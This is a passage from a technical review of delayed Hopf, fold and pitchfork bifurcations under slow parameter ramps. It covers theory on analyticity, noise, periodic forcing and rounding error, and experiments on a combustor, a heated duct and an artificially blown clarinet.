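The detour requires equations that are defined at complex times, as analytic equations are. Analyticity also matters for a more physical reason, as the worked example shows. The delay persists only if the pushes cancel over each rotation, and they cancel almost completely only if the push varies very smoothly.

If the steady state moves with the parameter up to the threshold and then stops abruptly, the pushes before and after the threshold no longer cancel, and the residue rises from e^(−ω²/2ε) to about ε/ω. With ω = 1, the system exits at 0.21 for ε = 0.01 and at 0.10 for ε = 0.001, no matter how early the ramp began. In this case, the delay shrinks to zero as the ramp slows.

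A smoother movement leaves a smaller residue, but even derivatives of every order do not make it small enough. Let the push vary as

h(τ) = Σ e^(−√k) cos(kτ), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

The coefficients fall faster than any power of k, so this function has derivatives of every order, but it has no convergent power series at the threshold. Measured in τ, the system rotates at the frequency ω/ε. However slow the ramp, the sum contains terms with k close to ω/ε, and their effects add up because they act in step with the rotation. These terms have size e^(−√(ω/ε)), which is tiny but much larger than e^(−ω²/2ε). The exit comes near √2(ωε)^(1/4), which for ω = 1 is about 0.14 at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 0.045 at ε = 10⁻⁶.

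Solutions of Neishtadt's infinitely differentiable counterexamples from the 1980s also leave the steady state within an interval that shrinks to the threshold as ε tends to zero. *Uncertainty Transformation via Hopf Bifurcation in Fast-Slow Systems* contrasts the long delays of analytic systems with the short delays of less smooth ones. One of its formulas for the short delay is √(M(ε)ε|ln ε|), where M grows without limit as ε tends to zero. The delay in the example above has this form, with M ≈ 2/(√ε|ln ε|).

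At a fixed ramp rate, the delay depends on how strongly the drift of the steady state forces the system at the system's own frequency, not on whether the drift is analytic or merely smooth, which no measurement can determine. An analytic drift can force the system almost as strongly as a merely smooth one. Analyticity matters for the claim about all slower ramps, because it guarantees that the forcing decreases exponentially as ε decreases.

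### Neishtadt's theorem for the generic case

The worked example and Shishkova's are exceptional because the steady state passes smoothly through the point where the eigenvalue vanishes, which is τ = −iω in the worked example. At both real and complex parameter values, an eigenvalue that reaches zero usually signals a saddle-node bifurcation, in which two steady states merge. Near the complex time τ_c of the merger, the position of the steady state varies as the square root of τ − τ_c. The point τ_c is called a branch point of order 2, because a circuit around it leads from one steady state to the other.

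The FitzHugh–Nagumo nerve model from the previous section has such points. Its resting voltage v and current I satisfy

I = 2.5v + v(v − 0.2)(v − 1)

The product of the linearization's two eigenvalues is zero exactly where dI/dv = 0, which is where two resting voltages merge. With the constants used in 1989, this happens at v ≈ 0.40 ± 0.86i, where the current I is about 0.95 ± 1.27i.

In June 2026 Neishtadt proved a theorem for this generic case. He assumes that the neutral paths sweep outwards from the threshold until they meet a single pair of such points, one above the real axis and its mirror image below. The neutral path through τ_c meets the real axis at an entry time τ₋ and an exit time τ₊. Any solution that starts reasonably near the steady state, and earlier than τ₋ by more than a constant times ε|ln ε|, settles to within order ε of the steady state and stays there until shortly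 before τ₊. By a time within order ε|ln ε| of τ₊, it has moved away by an amount that does not shrink with ε. At ε = 0.001, ε|ln ε| is about 0.007, but the theorem does not specify the constant that multiplies it.

The proof follows the solution along the path. Far from τ_c, the solution stays close to the steady state and a linear approximation is enough. Within a distance of about ε^(2/3) of τ_c, the two merging steady states are too close together for this, and a simpler nonlinear equation takes over, the Riccati equation

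dz₁/dt = c(τ − τ_c) + az₁²

One special solution of this equation follows the steady state along the incoming half of the path, and a different one follows it along the outgoing half. Neishtadt attributes the maximum delay to the gap between these two solutions. When the system passes τ_c, it is about ε^(1/3) away from the outgoing solution. Since the rest of the path is neutral, the system is still about ε^(1/3) from the steady state when it returns to the real axis at τ₊. There the steady state repels strongly, and the distance grows to order one in a slow time of order ε|ln ε|.

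In Shishkova's example, a and the coefficient that determines c both vanish. The steady state therefore has no branch point at τ_c, and the two halves of the neutral path meet there at a right angle, as in the worked example, rather than at the generic 120°. The rule for the buffer point is the same in both cases, so calculations that located it by Shishkova's construction also give the right leading value when the steady state has a branch point.

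The theorem does not cover the other type of obstacle, where the two critical eigenvalues coincide. Analysing the nerve model may require such a result, because its eigenvalues also coincide at currents of about 0.95 ± 0.48i. Those points lie closer to the real axis than the zeros, and the expanding paths may well reach them first. The two eigenvalues can also meet on the real axis. *Bifurcation delay* (2009) examines such a case, in which disturbances around the steady state first spiral inwards, then outwards, and finally grow without rotating.

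### Passage through a fold and a pitchfork

The Riccati equation at τ_c is the equation of an ordinary saddle-node bifurcation, or fold, with complex numbers in place of real ones. For real numbers it describes what happens when a ramp carries a system past the point where its steady state disappears. Bergeot, Berglund and Zogheib (2025), in *The dynamic saddle-node bifurcation with noise on the slow variable*, write it as

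ε dx/dy = y + x²

where y is the ramped parameter. For negative y there is a stable steady state at x = −√(−y), and for positive y there is none. Close to the fold, the system's response slows down. It needs a time of about 1/√|y| to adjust, while the parameter reaches the fold in a time |y|/ε. These times are equal when |y| is about ε^(2/3). From then on the system can no longer follow its steady state, and it is about ε^(1/3) away when the fold arrives. In the noise-free case x runs off to infinity at y = 2.338 ε^(2/3), where −2.338 is the first zero of the Airy function, which solves the equation f″(y) = y f(y). The delay at a fold is thus only the time that the system takes to get away after its steady state has gone.

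At a pitchfork bifurcation, as at a Hopf bifurcation, the steady state still exists after it loses stability, but nearby solutions do not rotate around it. In the Lorenz ramps of the previous section, the state without flow stayed fixed and the delay was long. Berglund notes that the long delay depends on the steady state not moving. If it moves, solutions normally switch promptly to one of the two new stable states, whereas at a Hopf bifurcation the delay persists.

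A constant push δ has the same effect on a pitchfork. The equation for small x is

ε dx/dτ = τx + δ

and the sum of all pushes contains no cancelling factor. After the threshold, x is about δ√(2π/ε) e^(τ²/2ε). The delay is then proportional to √ε, apart from a logarithm, and it vanishes as the ramp slows. The frozen equation gives a simple reason. With its cubic term it is dx/dt = μx − x³ + δ, and for any δ above zero one stable steady state continues smoothly from negative to positive μ. The system just follows it to the upper branch, without ever losing stability.

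The next table compares exit points for ramps that start at −2. The Hopf example has ω = 1 and h = 1, and the pitchfork has a push of δ = 10⁻⁶. Both start with a deviation of 0.1 and exit when the amplitude reaches 0.1.

| Ramp rate ε | Hopf, moving steady state | Pitchfork, small constant push | Fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.023 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.035 | 0.0050 |

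At all three ramp rates, the push on the Hopf system, εh, is at least a hundred times the push on the pitchfork. Only the rotation keeps this push from ending the delay early.

### Systems extended in space

In a tissue or a chemical reactor, the push can also differ from place to place. Kaper and Vo placed the complex Ginzburg–Landau equation from the previous section on a line and added a source whose strength could differ between points but stayed constant in time. They set ω = 0.5 and ε = 0.01 and started the ramp at −1, early enough for the buffer point to determine the exit. With a uniform source, the whole line began to oscillate together at μ = 0.5. With a source concentrated around the centre, oscillation began there, again at μ = 0.5, and later at points further out.

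The buffer point becomes a curve, with an exit value for each position x. Kaper and Vo derived it by treating each spatial wavelength separately, in the same way as the single equation above. For a source proportional to e^(−x²/4σ) and no diffusion, it is

μ² = ω² + εx²/(2σ)

As with the bump-shaped disturbance in the previous section, the push is weaker further from the centre, so it needs more growth before the exit. With σ = 0.25, the formula gives an exit at μ = 0.87 for x = 5. Diffusion spreads the push outwards, so distant points leave earlier. With a diffusion coefficient of 0.01, the full formula gives an exit there at about μ = 0.60. At μ = 0.55, the centre already oscillates while the line at x = 5 is still at rest.

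The curve hardly depends on the strength of the source, which enters only through a logarithm multiplied by ε. When Kaper and Vo raised the strength a hundredfold, the formula still matched their simulations. For ramps that start between −ω and the threshold, the usual memory effect remains.

They found the same pattern in a model of electrical activity in pituitary cells, in which a slowly falling current carries the cells through a subcritical Hopf bifurcation. When the cells were uncoupled, the delay hardly varied from cell to cell, even with an extra current applied around the centre of the row. When diffusion coupled the cells, the delay became clearly shorter near the centre, where the extra current was largest, while distant cells kept almost the delay of an isolated cell.

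## How noise and periodic forcing shorten the delay

A long delay requires the deviation from the steady state to become extremely small before the parameter reaches the threshold. In a real system, turbulence, electrical noise and thermal agitation keep disturbing the state, so the deviation stops shrinking at the size these disturbances maintain. It then needs less growth to become visible, and the system leaves the steady state earlier.

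### The size that noise maintains

The simplest model has a single coordinate x and a noise term:

dx = μx dt + σ dW, with μ = εt

Here dW is white noise, meaning independent random kicks, and σ sets their strength. If μ stays fixed at a negative value, the kicks and the contraction balance when x has a typical size of σ/√(2|μ|). For σ = 10⁻³ and μ = −0.5, this size is 10⁻³. As μ rises towards zero, the contraction weakens and the typical size increases.

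The size after the threshold follows from the same kind of sum as for a moving steady state, in which a push at the parameter value s changes by the factor e^((μ²−s²)/2ε) by the time the parameter reaches μ. Those pushes nearly cancel, but random kicks have no fixed direction, so their mean squares simply add up. Since the parameter needs a time ds/ε to cross a small interval ds, the mean square of x is

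E[x²] = (σ²/ε) e^(μ²/ε) ∫ e^(−s²/ε) ds

The integral runs from the start of the ramp to μ. Once μ is well past √ε, and if the ramp began well before −√ε, it equals √(πε). The typical size, meaning the square root of the mean square, is therefore

σ(π/ε)^(1/4) e^(μ²/2ε)

Setting this equal to an exit amplitude r_out gives the exit point:

μ_out² = 2ε ln[r_out / (σ(π/ε)^(1/4))]

This formula does not depend on the starting point. The kicks, like the pushes from a moving steady state, matter only if they arrive within about √ε of the threshold.

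For σ = 10⁻³ and ε = 0.01, the factor (π/ε)^(1/4) is 4.2, so the deviation must grow about 24-fold, from 0.0042 to 0.1. Since ln 24 ≈ 3.2, μ_out² is 0.063 and the exit is at about μ = 0.25, half the noise-free value for a ramp from −0.5. At ε = 0.001, with the same noise, the exit is at about 0.07. Reducing the noise a thousandfold, to σ = 10⁻⁶, moves the exit at ε = 0.01 only to about 0.45, because σ appears inside a logarithm.

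Noise has no effect if it is weaker than what remains of the starting deviation. For the ramp from −0.5 with a starting deviation of 0.1, the two are equal at σ ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁸ when ε = 0.01 and at σ ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁵⁷ when ε = 0.001. In practice, noise is always stronger than the second value, so it controls the exit at ε = 0.001.

### The dependence on ramp rate reverses

The table compares exit points with and without noise, for a starting deviation and an exit amplitude of 0.1. With noise, ramps from −0.5 and −1 exit at the same point, to the precision shown.

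| Ramp rate ε | No noise, start −0.5 | No noise, start −1 | σ = 10⁻⁶, either start | σ = 10⁻³, either start | Time delay at σ = 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 25 |
| 0.003 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 44 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 72 |

Without noise, the delay depends on where the ramp began and hardly at all on the ramp rate. Noise removes the dependence on the starting point and makes the delay increase with the ramp rate, roughly in proportion to √ε. In the table, a tenfold faster ramp makes the delay in the parameter 3.5 times larger but the delay in time almost three times shorter. Bonciolini and colleagues saw the same combination in their combustor model.

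These two behaviours explain some of the conflicting published statements about ramp rate, because a claim that holds for noise-free equations can fail for the same system with a little noise.

The formula gives a typical exit, but individual runs scatter around it. After the threshold, further noise has little effect, and x grows almost deterministically from an amount that varies randomly between runs. This amount is normally distributed, so some runs start growing from unusually close to zero and leave late. For σ = 10⁻³ and ε = 0.01, the median exit of the linear equation is 0.27, and nine runs in ten leave between 0.22 and 0.34. *A noise-controlled dynamic bifurcation* derives the distribution of exit values for this linear problem and reports excellent agreement with simulated paths.

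### Three regimes of noise

The linear equation cannot describe what happens once x is large. Berglund and Gentz (2000), in *Pathwise description of dynamic pitchfork bifurcations with additive noise*, proved what individual noisy paths do in the equation

dx = (μx − x³) dt + σ dW

and in a class of similar ones. They followed whole paths because a probability distribution that is narrow at every moment can still hide large excursions by single paths. If σ is well below √ε, a typical path stays within a distance of order σ/ε^(1/4) of the noise-free solution until μ reaches √ε. It then leaves the neighbourhood of the unstable state, with high probability before μ reaches a constant times √(ε|ln σ|). Afterwards it settles near one of the two new stable states, x = ±√μ.

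The probability that a path leaves a strip h times as wide as the typical spread is at most a constant times e^(−κh²), where κ is close to ½. For ε = 0.01 and a ramp starting at −0.5, the constant is about 1,200, so the bound falls below 1% only when the strip is at least about five times as wide as the spread.

In *Beyond the Fokker-Planck equation*, Berglund and Gentz (2001) distinguish three regimes for this pitchfork bifurcation.

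**Exponentially small noise.** If σ is below e^(−K/ε) for some positive constant K, the delay does not shrink to zero as the ramp slows. If K is also large enough, most paths follow the noise-free solution to the exit and end up in the same stable state. In the linear formula, noise of strength e^(−K/ε) puts the exit near √(2K), unless the starting point sets an earlier exit. For a ramp from −0.5, the starting point sets the exit when K is above about 0.125.

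**Intermediate noise.** If σ is above e^(−1/ε^p) for some p below 1, but well below √ε, the delay lies between √ε and a constant times √(ε|ln σ|) with high probability. This delay shrinks to zero as the ramp slows, and Berglund and Gentz call it "microscopic".

When the noise is strong, with σ at √ε or more, paths make large excursions around the threshold and can switch between the two new states several times before settling. This happens because the stable states are only ε^(1/4) away from zero when μ reaches √ε, and the spread of the paths, σ/ε^(1/4), is at least as large. A single exit point no longer describes the transition, so Berglund and Gentz suggest recording both when a path first leaves the neighbourhood of the old state and when the new states become attractive enough to hold it.

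The noise in a device usually does not depend on the ramp rate, so slowing the ramp moves the system from one noise regime to the next. With σ = 10⁻³ and a ramp from −0.5, noise begins to control the exit when ε falls below about 0.04, and the strong-noise regime starts near ε = 10⁻⁶.

Berglund and Gentz recommend the intermediate regime for sweeping a parameter to map a system's stable states, because it avoids both a long delay and a blurred picture. In this regime, the ramp rate ε is well above σ² and well below roughly 1/|ln σ|. For σ = 10⁻³, ε should therefore be well above 10⁻⁶ and well below about 0.1. Adding noise on purpose allows faster sweeps but blurs the picture more. The delay can also be used to estimate the noise already in a system. If a delay appears at one ramp rate and vanishes when the sweep is repeated at a slower rate ε₁, the noise is of order e^(−constant/ε₁).

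Noise also determines which of the two new states a path reaches. Without noise, a path that starts at a positive x ends up at +√μ. In the intermediate regime, it is almost equally likely to reach either state. Berglund and Gentz's estimate gives a bias toward +√μ of about 10⁻⁴ for a start at μ₀ = −0.5 and x₀ = 0.1 with ε = 0.01 and σ = 10⁻³.

### How far the results carry over to a Hopf bifurcation

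The three regimes are theorems about a single coordinate, and a Hopf bifurcation involves two. For the standard model, a simple change of viewpoint closes most of the gap. An observer who rotates with the oscillation at frequency ω no longer sees the term iωz, and white noise of equal strength in both coordinates looks the same in the rotating view as in the fixed one. What remains is

dz = (μz − |z|²z) dt + noise

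This is a pitchfork equation whose new stable states form a circle instead of two points. While z is small, each of its two coordinates satisfies the linear noisy equation, so the formula for the typical size still applies.

The second coordinate doubles the mean square of the amplitude, which moves the exit for σ = 10⁻³ and ε = 0.01 only from 0.25 to 0.24. Late exits become rarer because they require both coordinates to be close to zero at once, and nine runs in ten leave between 0.21 and 0.29. Noise now makes the phase of the oscillation random, whereas with one coordinate it determined which of two states the system reached.

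Most systems with a Hopf bifurcation do not have this symmetry, and the published theorems cover only parts of the problem. Berglund and Gentz prove that noisy paths stay concentrated near the steady state in systems with any number of variables, including oscillating ones. They assume that every eigenvalue has a real part that stays below a fixed negative number, so their result applies to the approach to a Hopf bifurcation but not to the passage through it.

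*Uncertainty Transformation via Hopf Bifurcation in Fast-Slow Systems* covers the slow passage with randomness only in the parameter's starting value. The system then evolves without noise, so each exit still depends on its start. In the standard model, the distribution of exits is the mirror image of the distribution of starts, provided that no start is early enough for the buffer point to matter. No analytic system can produce this mirror image shifted by a fixed amount, because the shifted relation would also have to hold for starts right at the threshold, which have no delay. Trajectories that start before the critical entry value all leave near the buffer point, so a wide range of starts can produce a spike of exits there, with the remaining exits spread out.

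If the steady state moves and there is also noise, the solution leaves at whichever limit the parameter reaches first. For fast oscillations this is the noise limit, but for slow ones the buffer point can come first. With ω = 0.3, ε = 0.01 and a steady state that moves by one unit per unit of μ, the drift alone ends the delay near μ = 0.27. Noise of 10⁻⁶ would not end it until μ = 0.45, so the noise has little effect here.

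### Which disturbances count

Noise shortens the delay only if it keeps acting when the deviation is small. Noise that multiplies the deviation, as in

dx = μx dt + σx dW,

fades along with it. Fluctuations in the growth rate have this form. They make ln x wander at random instead of setting a floor for x. In the ramp from −0.5 to 0.5 with ε = 0.01, noise of σ = 0.1 changes ln x by about 1 either way, and this moves the exit by only about 0.02. *A noise-controlled dynamic bifurcation* likewise finds that multiplicative noise does not take control of the exit as additive noise does. In a burner, however, a fluctuating fuel supply also shifts the steady state itself, and these shifts act as additive kicks.

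Real noise, unlike white noise, does not contain all frequencies equally. Berglund and Gentz consider coloured noise, whose values are correlated over time, with the correlation decaying at a rate γ. This correlation narrows the spread of paths in a stable state from σ/√(2|a|) to σ/√(2(γ + |a|)), where a is the growth rate. They expect the delay at the pitchfork to be longer than with white noise and shorter than without noise. *A noise-controlled dynamic bifurcation* also reports a later average exit for coloured noise.

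For a Hopf bifurcation, the effect of noise also depends on the oscillation frequency ω, because a rotating deviation accumulates only noise near that frequency. The coloured noise of Berglund and Gentz is weak at low frequencies, which affect a pitchfork bifurcation most. At frequency ω, its power is ω²/(ω² + γ²) times that of white noise. With ω = 1 and γ = 0.1, this is 1% lower, and the exit is practically the same as with white noise.

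Periodic forcing is the extreme case, with all its strength at a single frequency. In 1989 Baer, Erneux and Rinzel found that periodic forcing close to a system's own frequency can shorten the delay. The calculation for a moving steady state explains why the frequency has to be close. Adding a term Fe^(iΩt) to the standard model, with forcing strength F and frequency Ω, gives a growing part of size

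F√(2π/ε) e^([μ² − (Ω−ω)²]/2ε)

and therefore an exit at

μ_out² = (Ω − ω)² + 2ε ln[r_out / (F√(2π/ε))]

In a frame rotating at frequency ω, the forcing rotates at Ω − ω. Its pushes cancel almost completely if the two frequencies are far apart, but all point in the same direction if they match. As the ramp slows, the parameter value at exit approaches |Ω − ω|, so the forcing creates a buffer point there. The constant push from a moving steady state is the special case Ω = 0, with a buffer point at ω.

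With F = 10⁻⁶, ε = 0.001 and a ramp from −0.5, forcing at exact resonance moves the exit from 0.50 to 0.12. The exit occurs at 0.16 when the frequencies differ by 0.1 and at 0.32 when they differ by 0.3. At a difference of 0.5, the forcing has no visible effect. Forcing far from resonance can therefore leave the delay intact even when it is much stronger than resonant forcing that removes most of the delay. In the FitzHugh–Nagumo nerve model, the natural frequency changes as the current rises, and resonance depends on its value near the threshold, where forcing has the most effect.

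### Rounding error as noise

Computer simulations add their own noise. A computer stores each number to a limited number of digits, so rounding slightly perturbs the solution at every step. Baer, Erneux and Rinzel reported in 1989 that rounding error affects the computed exit and that fluctuations near 10⁻⁸ are enough to shorten the delay.

An estimate for their nerve model shows that such a small size is plausible. In the ramp described earlier, with the current rising from 0.05 at ε = 5 × 10⁻⁴, the voltage mismatch at the start is about 0.01. By the time the moving state becomes unstable, the mismatch has shrunk by a factor of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, calculated by integrating the growth rate. That leaves a few billionths, which is smaller than fluctuations of 10⁻⁸. Single-precision numbers near the resting voltage of 0.1 are spaced about 7 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so single-precision arithmetic would also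 disturb the result. Double precision, with a spacing of about 10⁻¹⁷, has the same problem when the ramp is roughly twice as slow.

Bergeot, Almeida and colleagues (2013), in *Prediction of the dynamic oscillation threshold in a clarinet model*, tested how closely rounding error resembles noise. Their clarinet model advances in steps, each lasting as long as a pressure wave takes to travel down the tube and back. Its silent state loses stability through a flip bifurcation, in which the pressure begins to alternate between two values at successive steps. The noise-free theory has the same form as for a Hopf bifurcation, with the logarithm of the growth factor per step replacing the growth rate.

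The noise-free theory predicted a threshold that depends on the starting pressure and not on the ramp rate. In simulations with standard precision, about 15 digits, the sound began far below the predicted pressure, at a value that changed with the ramp rate but did not depend on the starting pressure over a wide range. The simulations approached the theory only when the computer used thousands of digits, except for ramps that began close to the threshold, where trajectories contract so little that standard precision is enough.

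Bergeot and colleagues then added random noise and compared its effect with that of rounding error, averaging over 20 runs. Noise of size 10⁻ⁿ in a high-precision simulation gave about the same threshold as a simulation with n digits and no added noise. With noise fixed at 10⁻³⁰, extra digits raised the threshold up to about 30 digits and had no effect beyond that, with an abrupt change between the two behaviours.

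A simulation of the standard model can show a long delay merely because of the coordinates in which the equations are written. The model's steady state is exactly zero, and floating-point numbers keep their relative precision however small they get. Double precision can represent a deviation of 5 × 10⁻⁵⁶, and the rounding errors shrink with the deviation, like multiplicative noise, so the simulation shows the full noise-free delay. If the steady state is at 0.1 instead, every rounding error is about 10⁻¹⁷ regardless of the deviation, and the long delay disappears.

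### A reed instrument with noisy breath

In *Analytical prediction of delayed Hopf bifurcations in a simplified stochastic model*, Bergeot and Vergez (2022) did the noise calculation for a physical model with a true Hopf bifurcation. The model describes a clarinet-like instrument with one air-column resonance and a reed that acts as a spring. Its control parameter is the blowing pressure, scaled so that the reed closes completely at 1. White noise represents turbulence in the player's breath. With their parameter values, the silent state becomes unstable at a blowing pressure of about 0.37.

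They write the pressure in the mouthpiece as a cosine whose amplitude x changes slowly, and average the equation over one cycle. This leaves a single noisy equation for x, whose Hopf bifurcation has become a pitchfork. The growth rate is not a straight line in this model, because it flattens as the pressure rises. If y is the blowing pressure above the threshold, A(y) the growth rate integrated from the threshold to y, and a′ the slope of the growth rate at the threshold, their condition for the exit amounts to

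A(y) = ε ln[(x₀/σ)(a′ε/π)^(1/4)]

Here x₀ is both the starting and the exit amplitude. When the growth rate equals y, this is the formula for the single noisy coordinate.

The paper's main example starts 0.34 below the threshold with x₀ = 0.01 and ε = 0.002. At this value of ε, the blowing pressure would rise from zero to the closing value in about half a second. The table gives the exits that the paper's formulas imply for its three simulated noise levels.

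| Noise σ | Exit above the threshold | Controlled by |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹¹ | 0.54 | starting pressure |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.35 | noise |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.20 | noise |

A simpler formula, which approximates the growth rate as linear, gives 0.32 and 0.19 for the two noisy cases. It is more accurate for stronger noise because the exit is then closer to the threshold.

Without noise, if the clarinet loses no energy and the player begins from almost zero pressure, the note should start only when the blowing pressure reaches 1, where the reed has closed the channel. Bergeot and Vergez remark that such a clarinet would never play. Damping does not change this conclusion, but even very weak noise does. In the table, with noise of 10⁻⁴, the note starts at a blowing pressure of about 0.57.

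They compared the formulas with simulations of both the original oscillator and the averaged equation, using 50 runs at each noise level. In each case the root-mean-square amplitude returned to its starting value close to the predicted pressure. They also ran 2,000 simulations per noise level, and the histograms of the values at y = 0.15 matched the predicted bell curve. The agreement supports the averaging and the other approximations for this model and these settings, but it does not prove them, and the comparison included no measurements on an instrument.

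Dropping the term proportional to σ²/x from the averaged equation changes the exit only slightly. This term pushes the amplitude away from zero. It is dropped because the noise is weak, but it is not small when x is small. Without it, the equation describes one coordinate of the oscillation, such as the pressure, instead of the amplitude. Restoring it doubles the mean square, which for σ = 10⁻⁴ lowers the exit from 0.20 to about 0.185. The effect is small because the change again enters through a logarithm.

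The noise level at which the ramp's starting point stops affecting the delay falls steeply as the ramp slows. Bergeot and Vergez put it at 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for ε = 0.002, 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ for ε = 0.001 and 1.4 × 10⁻⁶⁹ for ε = 2 × 10⁻⁴. They conclude that a noise-free simulation at the slowest of these rates would need at least 69 digits of precision. This holds if rounding errors have a fixed absolute size. But the resting pressure in their equations is zero, and floating-point rounding errors shrink with the pressure, so ordinary floating-point arithmetic may need far fewer digits.

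They say that a delay loses its meaning above σ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻³ for ε = 0.002. Their limit is much lower than the √ε ≈ 0.045 of Berglund and Gentz because the two are defined differently. Theirs is the noise level that brings the amplitude to the chosen exit value of 0.01 by the time the blowing pressure reaches the threshold, so a tenfold larger exit value would raise it tenfold. The limit of Berglund and Gentz depends on the distance between the new stable states and is unaffected by the choice of exit value.

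## Delays measured in combustors, wind instruments and other experiments

When noise limits the delay, the delay depends on the ramp rate instead of the starting point. An experimenter could test for this by repeating a ramp at several rates and from several starting points. The three most detailed experiments here involve sound from a gas flame, an electrically heated duct and a clarinet. The duct and clarinet experiments varied the ramp rate, but none of the three varied the starting point.

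### A gas flame ramped a hundred times

Gas turbines change power quickly to balance an electricity grid, as aircraft engines do at take-off, and both can pass through conditions in which the flame starts to oscillate. Bonciolini and colleagues studied such a passage in a small combustor with a heat output of about 12 kilowatts. Methane and air heated to 300 °C flow into the chamber at 10 metres per second through a ring of eight curved blades, which swirl the gas to hold the flame in place. The control parameter is the equivalence ratio, the amount of fuel divided by the amount the air could burn completely. It ranged from 0.580 to 0.635, so the flame always had more air than it needed.

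The experimenters first held the mixture at one fixed ratio at a time and recorded the pressure for a long period. At the lowest ratios they found only small fluctuations, and at the highest a steady oscillation. In between, the chamber switched back and forth between quiet and loud because turbulence kept pushing it between the two states. Rest and oscillation are therefore both stable over a range of mixtures, as they are near a subcritical Hopf bifurcation.

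If the mixture stays constant for long enough, turbulence removes the usual hysteresis of a subcritical bifurcation, because the chamber spends a fixed share of its time in each state regardless of its history.

In each cycle, the equivalence ratio rose from 0.580 to 0.635 in 4 seconds, stayed there for 10 seconds, fell back in 4 seconds and stayed at 0.580 for another 10. One upward ramp lasted about 600 oscillation periods. The experimenters repeated the cycle 100 times, which took about 47 minutes. At each of seven equivalence ratios, they then compared the distribution of amplitudes over the hundred ramps with the distribution recorded while the ratio was held fixed at that value.

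Ramping the mixture brought the hysteresis back. At mixtures where the fixed-mixture recordings contained both quiet and loud periods, the chamber tended to stay quiet on the way up and loud on the way down. Bonciolini and colleagues call this dynamic hysteresis. It occurs because the ramp crosses the range in which both states are stable before turbulence has had time to switch the chamber between them. The lag was easiest to see on the way down, when the typical amplitude was larger than at the same mixture held constant.

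All the laboratory ramps had the same speed, so the finding that faster ramps lengthen the delay comes from a model. The model keeps only the dominant sound wave in the chamber and expands the flame's response to it in powers of the pressure p:

d²p/dt² + ω₀²p = (2ν + κp² − cp⁴) dp/dt + noise

The growth rate ν of small oscillations stands in for the equivalence ratio. The term with κ makes the bifurcation subcritical, the term with c limits the growth, and white noise represents turbulence. Averaging over a cycle gives an equation for the amplitude A. With κ = 8 and c = 2, the values used in the simulations, and without noise, it becomes

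dA/dt = νA + A³ − A⁵/8

Without noise, and if ν changes very slowly, the system jumps at ν = 0 to an amplitude of about 2.8, and it drops back to rest at ν = −2 when ν decreases again. If a fast ramp delays the jump until ν = 5, the limit cycle there has an amplitude of about 3.4. In this model, the delay makes the jump about a fifth larger, with about 40% more acoustic energy. In a supercritical system, by contrast, there would be no jump without the delay.

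They ramped ν from −4.5 to 5.5 in 1 second and in 0.2 seconds. They tracked the distribution of A both by simulating many noisy ramps and by solving the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a probability distribution spreads and drifts over time. The two methods agreed closely.

The noise in these simulations is strong. Linear theory gives a typical amplitude of about 0.44 at ν = −4.5, already a sixth of the amplitude of the limit cycle that appears at ν = 0. The ramps are also short, and in the faster one a small disturbance shrinks by only about a fifth before the threshold, so later growth has little contraction to cancel. Most of the delay is the time an oscillation takes to grow from the size set by the noise while ν keeps rising.

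Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) used coloured noise in a similar model in *Rate-dependent tipping-delay phenomenon in a thermoacoustic system with colored noise*. With faster ramps, the transition again occurred at higher parameter values, but sooner in real time. On the upward ramp, the system was less likely to be between the quiet and loud states than with white noise, so the change was more abrupt.

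### A heated duct at many ramp speeds

Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, used a quieter system, mainly to test warning signals. It is a horizontal duct one metre long, with a hot wire mesh 27.5 centimetres from one end and a steady airflow of 100 litres a minute. Sound waves in the duct change how quickly the mesh heats the passing air, and this uneven heating can amplify the sound, as the flame does in the combustor. The flow is smooth rather than turbulent, and the resting pressure fluctuations are only about 5 pascals.

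When they raised the heater power in steps and let the duct settle at each one, a loud oscillation appeared abruptly at about 600 watts. They take this power as the static threshold of a subcritical Hopf bifurcation. They then raised the voltage steadily from zero, at rates between 5 and 240 millivolts per second, and kept the power to at most 1,152 watts because the mesh might have melted above that. Power grows roughly as the square of the voltage, so it climbed at an increasing rate.

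The power keeps rising while the oscillation grows, so the exit point has to be defined. Pavithran and Sujith chose the moment when the pressure amplitude, averaged over one-second windows, increases fastest. By this measure, the delay grew with the ramp rate, which was 30, 60 or 120 millivolts per second. At the fastest of these, the delay was about 470 watts, so the sound set in near 1,070 watts, almost 80% above the static threshold. The voltage was only about a third above its threshold value, assuming the resistance of the mesh stayed constant. With still faster ramps, the power reached its maximum before any oscillation had developed, and the sound set in while the power was held there.

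The power rises from zero as the square of time. If the growth rate of small oscillations is proportional to the power minus 600 watts, the entry-exit relation predicts that, without noise, sound would start at 1,800 watts, three times the threshold. No ramp would then have produced a sound below the 1,152-watt limit. Ramps of up to 120 millivolts per second did, and the slower ones did so at lower power. Residual noise in the duct explains both why sound started below the predicted power and why the starting power depended on the ramp rate. The estimate is crude because the growth rate may not stay linear so far from the threshold. Pavithran and Sujith also point out that the mesh's resistance can change as it heats up, and that other properties of a real system may change along with the one being controlled.

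The delay might not increase with ramp rate in strongly turbulent systems, where fluctuations can push the state away from rest early. In the combustor model, the delay still increased with ramp rate under strong noise, but the point at which the state left rest varied considerably from run to run.

### A clarinet blown by a machine

A clarinet sounds when the blowing pressure is high enough for the reed to amplify pressure waves in the tube. In a lossless model of the instrument, the static threshold is one third of the pressure that closes the reed. Bergeot, Almeida and colleagues (2013), in *Response of an artificially blown clarinet to different blowing pressure profiles*, replaced the player with a Plexiglas chamber of 30 cubic centimetres and the lip with a foam pad. A valve adjusted the airflow every 40 microseconds to keep the pressure on its programmed profile. The instrument was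 a plain plastic tube attached to a clarinet's mouthpiece and barrel. It was 52 centimetres long in total and played at about 160 hertz.

In the main experiment, the blowing pressure rose at a constant rate from 0.2 kilopascals until a few seconds after the note began, then fell at the same rate. The experiment covered six rates between 0.1 and 2.7 kilopascals per second, with three runs at each. The valve reproduced the rates closely. The rate was 0.100 in all three runs at the slowest setting and ranged from 2.68 to 2.71 at the fastest.

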